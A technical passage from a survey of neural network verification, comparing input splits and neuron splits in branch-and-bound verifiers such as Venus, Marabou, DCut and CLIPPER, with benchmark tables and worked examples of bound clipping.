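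CORA makes similar angled cuts without changing coordinates. Koller and colleagues represent the input set, and the enclosing set at every layer, as projections of the same higher-dimensional cube. Some of the cube's coordinates describe the input, and others describe the errors from relaxing ReLUs. A neuron split becomes a flat cut through this cube. In their two-input example, the condition that one neuron's pre-activation is at most zero becomes $\beta_1 + \beta_2 \le 0$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the rescaled inputs. This condition also cuts the input square along a diagonal.

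### Fewer subproblems, but longer run times

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. ReluVal is an older verifier that halves the range of one input at a time, using gradients to choose which. Each instance pairs a property with a network, and the table gives the percentage of instances on which DCut did better.

| DCut compared with ReluVal | All properties | Property 1 (44 instances) | Property 3 (39 instances) |
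|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer subproblems | 93.53% | 86.36% | 100% |
| Lower average depth of proved subproblems | 45.82% | 22.72% | 87.17% |
| Shorter run time | 11.58% | – | – |

For two instances, Hjort and Rezine also plotted how many subproblems each verifier proved at each depth, where depth is the number of successive splits that led to a subproblem. To prove the property on the instance from property 1, DCut proved 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal proved 621,592, about 35 times as many. On the instance from property 3, DCut proved 64 and ReluVal proved 33,000, about 500 times as many.

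ReluVal was still usually faster, because DCut has to solve linear programs for every cut. But DCut took less than 10 seconds on 90.62% of the instances, averaging 0.69 seconds on those, and its longest run took 146 seconds.

DCut often needed fewer subproblems but proved them at a greater average depth. Hjort and Rezine suggest that it settles easy regions after a few cuts, so most of the remaining regions are difficult and need many more. Another possible reason is that its rule for choosing ReLUs sometimes selects poor ones. ReluVal proved many subproblems at some depths and few at others, while DCut's were spread more evenly. Hjort and Rezine take this as a sign that some of ReluVal's cuts contribute little to the proof. This fits the $\max(x, y)$ example, where halving $x$ stabilizes nothing until $y$ is halved too.

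These results do not isolate the effect of angled cuts, because DCut also stores earlier bounds and uses the linear relaxation from Neurify, ReluVal's successor, both of which can reduce the number of subproblems. Testing a version of DCut restricted to ordinary halving would have separated these effects. Hjort and Rezine suspect that angled cuts help most when a property depends on a strong correlation between some of the inputs, and they propose using a method that needs less computation elsewhere.

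### Why one halving does little with many inputs

Even without an awkward switching surface, an input split can have little effect because there are too many inputs. Take a first-layer neuron with $n$ inputs, all with the same absolute weight $|w|$ and the same half-width $r$. The length of its pre-activation range is $2n|w|r$. Halving one input moves one end of the range by $|w|r$, so the range shrinks by a fraction

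$$\frac{|w|r}{2n|w|r} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

| Inputs | Reduction from one halving | Boxes after halving every side once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 10% | 32 |
| 784 | 0.064% | about $10^{236}$ |
| 3,072 | 0.016% | about $10^{925}$ |

With 784 inputs, shortening the range by 10% requires halving 157 of them. If the verifier had to make these cuts everywhere in the box, it would produce $2^{157}$, or about $10^{47}$, smaller boxes.

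The number of unstable ReLUs a box needs for an input split to break even rises in the same proportion. Halving a small box once stabilizes about $1/(2n)$ of its unstable ReLUs, so the worst-case number of activation patterns falls only if the box has more than $2n$ unstable ReLUs. This threshold is 1,568 for an MNIST image and 10 for ACAS Xu. The MNIST control network that Xiao and colleagues trained for a radius of 0.1 averaged only 278 unstable ReLUs.

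The number of boxes that a diagonal surface crosses also grows faster with more inputs. Halving every input once doubles this number when there are two inputs and multiplies it by about $2^{n-1}$ when there are $n$. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the factor is about 16.

### Tests on networks with few and many inputs

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues compared input and neuron splits on several types of network. Their methods included BaBSB, which tests every input dimension before choosing one to split, and BaBSR, which estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the output bound. They also tested a MILP solver.

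| Test set | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | BaBSB solved the most problems |
| MNIST classifiers | 784 | BaBSR did best overall; BaBSB solved only some of the easy problems |
| TwinStream | 5, 10 or 25 | The MILP solver did best, and input splits did worst |
| PCAMNIST | 5 to 784 | Nearly all methods took longer as the number of inputs rose |

The results on ACAS Xu and MNIST fit the $1/(2n)$ calculation. Bunel and colleagues give two other reasons why input splits do badly on large networks. First, BaBSB needs two bound calculations per input to choose a cut, or 1,568 for an MNIST image, whereas BaBSR can score every ReLU in one backward pass. This problem is specific to BaBSB, because the α,β-CROWN score needs no extra bound calculations. Even when choosing a cut takes less computation, each cut still has a small effect. Second, a large network has many more unstable ReLUs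 than inputs, so a verifier that only cuts inputs ignores most of the possible splits.

Splitting on ReLUs did not always work better than splitting the input on the MNIST networks. BaBSB, which splits the input, solved some of the easy problems within 100 seconds, while four methods that split on ReLUs (Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB) solved none. reluBaB used a linear-programming solver to recalculate the bounds of every hidden neuron, which took too long on these networks. BaBSR chose better ReLUs to split and used hidden bounds that were looser but much faster to compute. On the smaller of the two MNIST networks, the MILP solver slightly outperformed even BaBSR on the hardest problems.

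Input splits can work poorly even when a network has few inputs, as they did on TwinStream. Bunel and colleagues designed its 81 problems so that the neurons in each layer are highly correlated, meaning that they weight the previous layer's outputs in similar proportions. Many ReLUs can then switch in nearly the same place, like the two copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. One neuron split can tighten the bounds of all of them, but halving the range of one input may leave them all unstable. This may explain why input splits did worst. The correlation also made BaBSR's scores inaccurate, because BaBSR scores each ReLU as though splitting it would leave the others unchanged.

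PCAMNIST comes closest to directly testing the effect of input dimension. Some of its networks have the same depth, width and margin but 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 or 784 inputs. More inputs made the problems harder for neuron splits and the MILP solver as well as for input splits. This supports the claim that high-dimensional problems are harder, but doesn't clearly show that input splits suffer most. The whole set contains only 27 networks, including those that vary other properties, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalizing from it.

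The timings in this comparison are also dated. On ACAS Xu, BaBSB took 1.8 seconds per subproblem because it used a linear-programming solver, while current verifiers bound thousands of subproblems at once. A search can therefore make many more input splits on a network with five inputs, but it still cannot make $10^{47}$ of them on an image.

In a more recent comparison in *PREMAP*, input splits also worked better for networks with few inputs. The task was to cover at least 75% of the inputs that lead to a chosen output with as few flat-sided pieces as possible, rather than to prove a property. The networks were controllers for balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and guiding an aircraft into formation (Dubinsrejoin).

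| Controller | Inputs | Pieces, input splits | Pieces, neuron splits | Seconds, input splits | Seconds, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

*PREMAP* attributes the smaller number of pieces mainly to input splits that stabilize several ReLUs at once. Input splits were slower on Lunarlander because the program tries every input before each split. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, these trials can exceed a GPU's memory, so the paper uses neuron splits there instead.

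Other recent studies do not compare input splits with neuron splits on networks with many inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses only neuron splits on its 690 image-classification problems. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both ACAS Xu and image classifiers on properties that compare the network's outputs for two nearby inputs. It compares splitting on a single neuron with splitting on the difference between that neuron's values for the two inputs.

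### How many inputs really matter

One objection to the $1/(2n)$ calculation is that inputs rarely matter equally. If only 10 of 784 pixels had a noticeable effect, a verifier could concentrate its splits on those 10, almost as if the problem had 10 inputs.

Input splitting works only if the same few inputs matter to many of the ReLUs. For a first-layer neuron, halving the interval of input $j$ shortens the neuron's pre-activation range by a fraction $|w_j|r_j / (2\sum_k |w_k|r_k)$. These fractions add up to 1/2 over the $n$ inputs, so they average $1/(2n)$ even when the weights are very unequal. A split that shortens one ReLU's range by much more than average may not shorten another's at all.

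In the larger MNIST network that Bunel and colleagues tested, each first-layer ReLU takes input from a window of only $4 \times 4$ pixels. If those 16 pixels have equal weight, halving one pixel's range shortens that ReLU's range by 1/32, or about 3%, which is much more than 0.064%. But away from the image's edges, each pixel lies in the windows of only 64 of the 3,136 first-layer ReLUs, and halving its range has no effect on the rest, so the average reduction over the layer is again 0.064%.

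The objection is much stronger when most inputs cannot change. An input with a half-width of zero adds nothing to any range, so $n$ in the formula becomes the number of inputs that can vary. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on changes to brightness or contrast, which have only a few dimensions although they affect every pixel.

Some inputs also seem to matter more than others when all of them can vary. On a set of 20 ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as the same verifier with the longest-side rule. Choosing the right input therefore made a large difference even among five, but this does not show how much it would help with hundreds.

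The image-patch experiments in *PREMAP* come closer to answering that question. The network was an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 ReLUs. Only the pixels inside a small patch could change, but each could take any value from black to white. The program split neurons to cover as much as possible of the set of altered images that the network still classifies correctly. The table gives its results with the better of two bounding methods.

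| Patch | Pixels that can vary | Pieces | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 3$, centre | 9 | 1 | 100% |
| $4 \times 4$, centre | 16 | 678 | 43% |
| $7 \times 7$, corner | 49 | 7 | 86% |
| $8 \times 7$, corner | 56 | 954 | 21% |

The 16 pixels at the centre were much harder to handle than the 49 in the corner, so the number of varying inputs alone is a poor measure of difficulty. *PREMAP* suggests that central pixels have more influence on the output and leave more ReLUs unstable. But these runs used only neuron splits, so they do not show whether halving the ranges of the influential pixels would have worked better. A direct test would gradually increase the number of varying pixels for one network and run both types of split each time, which none of these studies did.

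## Switching from input splits to neuron splits during the search

Lu and Kumar point out that branch and bound can split either the input box or a neuron at each step. One plan is to split the input box while each split stabilizes many ReLUs, then switch to neuron splits once input splits stabilize fewer.

### Why the better type of split can change

In a small box with 100 unstable ReLUs and five inputs that contribute equally, halving every input once halves the number of unstable ReLUs, according to the expected-count formula. Each of these five cuts therefore stabilizes about 10 ReLUs. The next five cuts start from 50 unstable ReLUs and stabilize about 5 each. But every cut doubles the number of boxes, however few ReLUs it stabilizes.

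The table continues this pattern, assuming every box matches the average. The last column gives the limit on the total number of activation patterns across all boxes.

| Successive cuts | Boxes | Unstable ReLUs per box | Stabilized by each of the last five cuts | Limit on patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | $2^{100}$ |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 10 | $2^{55}$ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 25 | 5 | $2^{35}$ |
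| 15 | 32,768 | 12.5 | 2.5 | $2^{27.5}$ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.25 | 1.25 | $2^{26.25}$ |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 3.1 | 0.6 | $2^{28.1}$ |

The limit falls until the 20th input split. After that, each input split stabilizes fewer than one ReLU per half, which is the break-even point, so the limit rises. A neuron split always fixes one ReLU in each case, so by this measure it is the better choice after the 20th split.

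In practice, a verifier should probably switch earlier. The first ten cuts lower the exponent by 65. The next ten lower it by less than 9 and multiply the number of boxes by 1,024. If the verifier has to run an exact solver on every remaining box, these later cuts may add more time than they save.

Input splits are also easy to distribute over many processors, which is another reason to make them first. Bunel and colleagues note that the verifier only has to change the input limits to create the two subproblems.

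### How Venus chooses its cuts

Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, describe a verifier called Venus that switches in this way. It processes each box as follows:

1. Halve the box along one input dimension and compute bounds on every ReLU in both halves.
2. Calculate the stability ratio of each half and take the average.
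3. Repeat for the other dimensions and select the cut with the highest average.
4. Decide whether this cut is worth making. If it is, put both halves back on the list of boxes to process. If not, pass the uncut box to a MILP solver.

The MILP solver then branches on the ReLUs that are still unstable. The property holds if the solver finds no counterexample in any box.

Venus cuts and solves boxes in parallel, so the MILP solver can start on some boxes while Venus is still cutting others. Each box switches to the solver at its own depth, and Venus does not cut it again after that, even if it turns out to be hard to solve.

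For networks with many inputs, Venus can also help the solver by looking for dependencies between ReLUs. For example, suppose a ReLU's pre-activation has an upper bound of 1.5, which includes a contribution of 2 from an earlier ReLU. If the earlier ReLU is inactive, the upper bound falls to −0.5, so the later one must be inactive too. Venus adds this rule to the MILP as a constraint, which excludes a quarter of all conceivable activation patterns. Venus tends to find more of these dependencies in narrower boxes because their bounds are tighter. An earlier input split can therefore make a later neuron split stabilize more ReLUs.

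### The score and the cutoff

To decide whether a cut is worth making, Venus calculates a score for the box and for each half:

$$\text{score}(p, d) = \frac{s(p) - s(P)}{d^{1/m}}.$$

Here $s(p)$ is the stability ratio of box $p$, $s(P)$ is the stability ratio of the original problem, and $d$ is the depth of the box. The original box has depth 1, and each cut adds 1. The user chooses $m$. Venus makes the cut only if the average score of the two halves is higher than the score of the uncut box.

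The numerator is the gain in the stability ratio since the start of the search. For the original box, this gain is zero, so Venus makes the first cut if it raises the average stability ratio at all. For a later box with a positive gain $g$, let $g'$ be the average gain of its two halves. The condition for a cut is then

$$\frac{g'}{(d+1)^{1/m}} > \frac{g}{d^{1/m}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g'}{g} > \left(\frac{d+1}{d}\right)^{1/m}.$$

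| Depth of the box | Required growth in the gain, $m = 20$ | Required growth in the gain, $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

In terms of ReLUs, suppose a network has 300 of them and the search reaches a box at depth 5 where 60 more are stable than at the start. With $m = 20$, a cut has to stabilize an average of 0.55 more ReLUs per half, so at least two in total. With $m = 4$, the average has to be 2.8, so at least six in total. At $m = 20$, Venus would therefore make a cut that stabilizes only one more ReLU in each half, even though the two halves together would have as many patterns as the uncut box.

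Botoeva and colleagues add a second rule for when the score still allows too many input splits. Venus stops splitting a box once its stability ratio exceeds a cutoff, whatever its score. They used $m = 20$ and a cutoff of 0.7 for ACAS Xu. For image classifiers, they used $m = 4$ and a cutoff of 0.4 to discourage input splits.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a box that reaches the cutoff has at most 90 unstable ones. Boxes where the score ends input splitting earlier can have more. With 90 unstable ReLUs, there are about $10^{27}$ possible activation patterns, so the approach relies on the MILP solver's bounds to rule out most of them at once.

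The four-neuron example shows both rules at work. The table follows part of the search with the ACAS Xu settings.

| Box | Depth | Stable ReLUs | Best cut | Average stable ReLUs in the halves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1 | 0 of 4 | $x_1$ | 2 | Cut |
| $x_1 \le 0$ | 2 | 2 of 4 | $x_2$ | 2.5 | Cut |
| $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | 3 | 3 of 4 | – | – | Pass to the MILP solver |
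| $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$ | 3 | 2 of 4 | $x_2$ | 3 | Cut |

The second cut increases the gain by 25%, far more than the required 2%. It leaves one box with a stability ratio of 0.75, which is above the cutoff. The MILP for that box needs only one yes-or-no variable, for the ReLU of $z_1$.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other verifiers on 172 ACAS Xu problems, with a one-hour limit per problem. Neurify relies on input splits for these networks. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines input and neuron splits. NSVerify passes the whole problem to a MILP solver. The last column of the table covers the 152 problems that Venus, Neurify and Marabou all solved.

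| Verifier | Problems solved | Total time (seconds) | Average time on shared problems (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 | 19,643 | 36.4 |
| Neurify | 167 | 23,629 | 16.8 |
| Marabou | 156 | 140,917 | 498.3 |
| NSVerify | 6 | 86,400 | – |

Botoeva and colleagues conclude from the gap between Venus and NSVerify that input splits are especially useful on networks with few inputs. The gap is large, but unlike NSVerify, Venus also uses symbolic bound propagation, adds constraints that tighten the MILP's relaxation, and runs several solvers at once. Dependencies cannot explain the gap, because Botoeva and colleagues turned them off in Venus for ACAS Xu.

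Their tests on MNIST indicate roughly how much the other differences matter. When input splits, dependencies and the extra constraints were all turned off, Venus solved 98 of 100 problems in half the time NSVerify took to solve 95. A factor of two is far too small to explain a difference of 170 to 6, so input splits probably explain most of that difference, unless the other differences matter much more on ACAS Xu.

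It is also unclear how many of the 172 problems NSVerify attempted. Its listed total of 86,400 seconds equals the 24-hour limit for the whole set, which is enough time for only about 24 one-hour timeouts. But the same table lists NSVerify as 30.77 times slower than Venus, which implies a total of about 604,000 seconds, roughly the time 166 timeouts would take.

The comparison with Neurify is more useful for judging the switch, because both verifiers make input splits and only Venus ends with a MILP solver. Venus solved three more problems, but Neurify was about twice as fast on the problems they both solved. Venus's total time was lower only because it timed out twice and Neurify timed out five times. This suggests that the switch helps with a few hard problems and slows down the easier ones. The evidence is weak, because the two programs also differ in their bounds and code.

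A cleaner test would run Venus with a range of cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0, Venus would pass the whole problem to the MILP solver. Raising the cutoff would allow more input splits, until at 1 only the score could stop them. Botoeva and colleagues do not report such a test, so their results do not show whether 0.7 is a good choice.

### Results on images

Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus with and without input splits on an MNIST network with two layers of 512 ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05. The averages cover the images that every version verified. "Tighter MILP" means that Venus added constraints to tighten the relaxation.

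| Version of Venus | Solved of 100 | Average time (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MILP | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| Basic MILP with input splits | 98 | 42.6 | 11,410 |
| Tighter MILP | 100 | 36.0 | 6,778 |
| Tighter MILP with input splits | 100 | 36.8 | 8,278 |
| Dependencies only | 98 | 25.8 | 9,729 |
| Everything | 100 | 26.5 | 5,953 |

Adding input splits did not increase the number of problems solved. It raised the average time slightly in both comparisons, while the total time fell by 16% with the basic MILP and rose by 22% with the tighter MILP. Dependencies, which help the solver with its neuron splits, reduced the average time by about a third.

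This agrees with the earlier calculation that one cut does little when there are 784 inputs. But Botoeva and colleagues do not report how many cuts Venus made. With a cutoff of 0.4, Venus would not cut a box if more than 40% of the ReLUs were already stable on it. The results therefore do not show whether the cuts achieved little or Venus rarely made them. Choosing a cut also takes time, because Venus, like BaBSB, tries every pixel.

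### Marabou's time limit

Marabou uses the solver's run time to decide when to split the input again. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe its divide-and-conquer mode:

1. Divide the original problem into one part per processor.
2. Run the solver on each part with a time limit. The solver splits on ReLUs whenever it needs to.
3. If the solver runs out of time, divide that part into four and allow 1.5 times as long for each.

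In the experiments, the initial time limit in seconds was 10% of the number of ReLUs, so the limit was 30 seconds for a network with 300 ReLUs. The limit was then 45 seconds for parts created after one timeout and 67.5 seconds for parts created after two.

Like Venus, Marabou starts with input splits and then moves to neuron splits, but it can return to input splits if the neuron splits take too long. It therefore identifies hard boxes by trying to solve them and does not have to predict them in advance.

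The disadvantage is that Marabou discards the solver's work after each timeout. Wu and colleagues prove that if every timeout produces $N$ new parts, and the original problem was divided into at least $N$ parts, then fewer than $1/N$ of all solver runs end in a timeout. To prove the case where the original problem was divided into exactly $N$ parts, suppose $t$ of the $n$ runs time out. Each timeout leads to $N$ further runs, and every run except the first comes from a timeout, so $n = Nt + 1$ and $t/n < 1/N$.

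With $N = 4$, fewer than a quarter of the runs are wasted. But the wasted share of the time can be much larger, because a run that times out uses its full time limit. If one run times out after 30 seconds and its four parts take one second each, one run in five is wasted, but it takes 30 of the 34 seconds.

Marabou can also divide the problem by fixing ReLUs instead of cutting the input box. Wu and colleagues tested both methods with the same solver, on eight processors with a one-hour limit. They also ran the solver on its own, on one processor. TinyTaxiNet is a pair of networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

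| Networks | Inputs | Problems | Solved without dividing | Solved with input splits | Solved with neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

The solver splits on ReLUs in all three versions, so only the outer splits differ. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one between Venus and NSVerify. On ACAS Xu, input splits worked slightly better than neuron splits. On the image networks, the version with input splits solved fewer problems than the solver without outer splits, even with eight times as many processors. This is probably because each part was almost as hard as the whole problem, so the solver kept timing out and starting again.

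Choosing the outer split by network type, with input splits for ACAS Xu and neuron splits for images, would have solved 559 of the 680 problems, only five more than neuron splits alone. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a default based on the same idea. When Marabou divides a problem, it splits the input box if there are at most ten inputs and splits on neurons otherwise.

Input splits also distributed well over many processors. Wu and colleagues ran Marabou on five hard ACAS Xu problems with up to 1,000 cloud workers, and the run time fell steadily as they added workers, up to more than a hundred.

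Wu and colleagues also tested Neurify, which proved 133 of the true ACAS Xu properties in a total of 1,438 seconds, while Marabou with input splits proved 130 in 48,954 seconds. Across all three sets of networks, however, Neurify solved very few problems after the first 1,500 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that it splits the input too often, which settles some problems quickly but makes the number of boxes grow exponentially on others. Marabou splits less often, so it is slower at first but solves more problems in the end.

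These results depend on how long a verifier takes to process each box. Newer verifiers that bound thousands of boxes at once can make many more input splits before switching to neuron splits becomes faster, at least on networks with only five inputs.

### Verifiers that can alternate at every step

Some verifiers support both split types but do not use them together. *PREMAP* presents a framework that can partition the inputs by splitting on input features, neurons or both, but its user selects one type for each run.

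Other verifiers change how they choose neurons during the search, but they don't change the type of split. For example, *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) ranks ReLUs by how much changing their states has affected the search so far. This ranking is inaccurate at first, so the verifier uses a fixed order near the top of the search tree. *Learning to Split* argues that no single rule suits every part of a search, and trains a program to choose the next split based on the current state of the search, though the program can choose only among ReLUs.

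CLIPPER, the verifier that Akinwande and colleagues introduced in 2026, mixes input splits and neuron splits within a search. It analyses networks that control a moving system, such as an aircraft, where each output of the network affects its next input. CLIPPER combines the network and the equations of motion over several time steps into one calculation. It can then split on a neuron or cut the range of a state variable, such as position or speed, at any time step. Cutting the range of a variable in the initial state is the same as an ordinary input split.

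To compare these options, CLIPPER backpropagates from the final bound to get its gradient with respect to each neuron and state variable. It uses the size of each gradient to estimate how much a split there would improve the bound, then makes the split with the largest estimate. It can therefore switch between split types at every step without a separate rule for switching.

CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark problems, while the next-best verifier, CORA, solved 8. Akinwande and colleagues also compared cutting at any time step with cutting only the initial state. With 96 subproblems, cutting at any time step gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% longer. They did not test CLIPPER without neuron splits, so the results do not show how much it gains from mixing the two types of split.

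CORA also compares input and neuron splits at each step, but Koller and colleagues consider the network's gradient a poor predictor of how much a split tightens the bounds. If they are right, CLIPPER may sometimes choose the wrong type of split.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier that would alternate between splitting and exact solving. When linear bounds cannot decide a subproblem, the verifier calls an exact solver that models only some of the unstable ReLUs exactly. If the solver finds no answer, the verifier splits the subproblem again, either by cutting the input region or by fixing a ReLU. This would avoid the one-way switch in Venus without relying on timeouts. The paper proves that the method is sound but only outlines how to test it.

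### Is the stability ratio a good trigger?

The stability ratio is a useful signal for switching because the verifier can calculate it from bounds it already has. It is also directly related to the size of the MILP, since each unstable ReLU adds a binary variable.

It also handles some diagonal switching surfaces well. In the $\max(x, y)$ example, halving either input leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ unstable in both halves. The average stability ratio does not improve, so Venus would pass the whole square to the MILP solver. This is the right choice because one neuron split completes the proof.

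But the ratio counts all ReLUs equally and doesn't measure how close the verifier is to proving the property. In the two-ReLU example from the start, the property is that $f$ stays below 1.25. After the cut at $x_1 = 0$, linear bounds prove this on the left half. But one ReLU is still unstable there, and cutting $x_2$ would raise the average stability ratio from 0.5 to 0.75. With its ACAS Xu settings, Venus would make this cut and give the MILP solver two boxes, although the solver could have verified the left half without branching. Checking the output bound before each cut would avoid this.

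The ratio also doesn't measure how much a split tightens the relaxation of ReLUs that stay unstable. Botoeva and colleagues note that the speed of a MILP search depends on the tightness of the relaxation as well as on the number of unstable ReLUs. In the four-neuron example, splitting the range of $x_2$ in half tightens the relaxation in both halves but leaves the stability ratio at zero.

Averaging the two halves causes a further problem. A cut that stabilizes five ReLUs in each half has the same average as one that stabilizes nine in one half and one in the other, although the even cut lowers the limit on the number of patterns much more. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use a score for neuron splits that takes this into account. If a split fixes $a$ neurons in one case and $b$ in the other, its score is

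$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

This gives about 2.3 for five and five, but 0.8 for nine and one. Venus could use the same formula to choose its input splits.

Davis and colleagues also look two splits ahead before choosing, because a split that seems weak at first can make the next one much more effective. Venus looks only one split ahead, so it may stop too early when two splits help only in combination. Looking further ahead takes more time, so Davis and colleagues recommend doing it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems.

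Venus's score can also let the search continue for too long, because it only checks whether the gains are slowing down. If every cut adds the same small amount $c$ to the stability ratio, a box at depth $d$ has a gain of $c(d-1)$ and its halves have a gain of $cd$. The gain grows by a factor of $d/(d-1)$, which is more than $(d+1)/d$, so the cut passes the test for every $m$ of 1 or more, however small $c$ is. With 784 inputs, the expected-count formula predicts small, steady gains like these for hundreds of cuts.

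Even with five inputs, the gains from input splits slow down too late for the score to trigger a timely switch. If the gains follow the average pattern in the first table, the score would end input splitting after about 15 successive cuts with $m = 4$ and about 30 with $m = 20$. Thirty cuts throughout the original box would produce about a billion boxes. A box with 180 unstable ReLUs out of 300 would reach the 0.7 cutoff after five cuts, which would produce only 32 boxes. On ACAS Xu, the cutoff probably matters much more than the score in deciding when Venus switches.

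However, the cutoff is a ratio, while the difficulty of a MILP depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs. A cutoff of 0.7 leaves at most 90 unstable ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. A cutoff of 0.4 allows up to 614 in the MNIST network and 1,228 in Botoeva and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which has 2,048 ReLUs. Users have to choose the ratio for each network by hand. A limit on the number of unstable ReLUs might need less adjustment, although the right number would still depend on the MILP solver and on how tight the bounds are.

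## Using neuron splits and output bounds to shrink the input box

Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive can also narrow the input box. When a verifier sets a first-layer ReLU to inactive, it requires a linear function of the inputs to be at most zero. Often only part of the box meets this condition. If that part fits into a smaller box, the verifier can continue with the smaller box, where more ReLUs may be stable, just as after an input split.

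### Hidden bounds that the search never updates

Many verifiers that split on neurons never compute this smaller box. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations compute the hidden bounds only once, as BaDNB does, and improve only the output bound during the search. In theory, β-CROWN could also tighten the hidden bounds with its multipliers, but a network usually has several orders of magnitude more hidden neurons than outputs, so the extra computation outweighs the gain.

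The old bounds stay valid, so the proofs are still correct. But a ReLU that earlier splits have forced into one state still counts as unstable, so the verifier keeps relaxing it and may waste a split on it.

Zhou and colleagues added Clip-and-Verify to α,β-CROWN. It uses the stored linear functions described earlier to tighten the hidden bounds. One method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box, and the other, complete clipping, tightens the bounds of individual neurons.

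### Relaxed clipping

Suppose every input that still matters must satisfy $g \cdot x + h \le 0$. To find the largest possible value of $x_i$ when $g_i > 0$, set every other input to the end of its range that makes the left side smallest. Solving for $x_i$ gives

$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{-h - \sum_{j \ne i} (g_j c_j - |g_j| r_j)}{g_i},$$

where $c_j$ and $r_j$ are the centre and half-width of the box in dimension $j$. If $g_i < 0$, the same expression is a lower limit on $x_i$. The verifier keeps the old limit if it is tighter. Zhou and colleagues prove that the result is the smallest box containing every input that satisfies the condition.

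The formula is easier to interpret in terms of $m$, the minimum of $g \cdot x + h$ over the old box. The function reaches this minimum at one corner, and moving $x_i$ away from that corner raises the function's value by $|g_i|$ per unit, so the new side length along $x_i$ is the smaller of $2r_i$ and $-m/|g_i|$. If $m$ is positive, no input in the box satisfies the condition, and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

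Zhou and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, whose pre-activations are

$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7.$$

Suppose a network has two inputs, with $x_1$ between −1 and 2 and $x_2$ between −2 and 1, and two ReLUs that are both unstable on this box. The input to the first ReLU is $z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6$. The verifier splits on this ReLU and considers the inactive case, $z_1 \le 0$. The minimum of $z_1$ on the box is −2, at the corner $(-1, 1)$, so $z_1$ can increase by at most 2 from there. Dividing 2 by the size of each input's coefficient gives the new side lengths. The side for $x_1$ shrinks from 3 to 2, and the side for $x_2$ from 3 to 2/7.

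| | Whole box | After clipping with $z_1 \le 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| $x_2$ | −2 to 1 | 5/7 to 1 |
| $z_1$ | −2 to 22 | −2 to 2 |
| $z_2$ | −13 to 5 | −13 to −19/7 |

The upper bound of $z_2$ is now negative, so the second ReLU is inactive and does not need to be split. The computed upper bound of $z_1$ is still 2, because the smallest box includes some points that violate the condition. The verifier can use 0 as the upper bound instead, since this case assumes $z_1 \le 0$.

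The property in the example is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is never negative. It holds in the inactive case, where both terms are zero. In the active case, clipping leaves the box unchanged, and the property is false. At the input $(2, 1)$, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 2, so the output is −1.

Relaxed clipping also works well on the four first-layer neurons used earlier, where splitting any one of them leaves the same number of activation patterns as with exact bounds. For example, if the verifier sets the ReLU of $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5$ to inactive, the square shrinks to $-1 \le x_1 \le -0.25$ and $-1 \le x_2 \le 0.5$. Two of the other three ReLUs become stable, which leaves two activation patterns.

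### Conditions from deeper neurons

For a deeper neuron, Clip-and-Verify clips the input box with the same kind of linear lower and upper functions that DCut cuts along. The lower function must be at most zero where the neuron is inactive, and the upper function must be at least zero where it is active.

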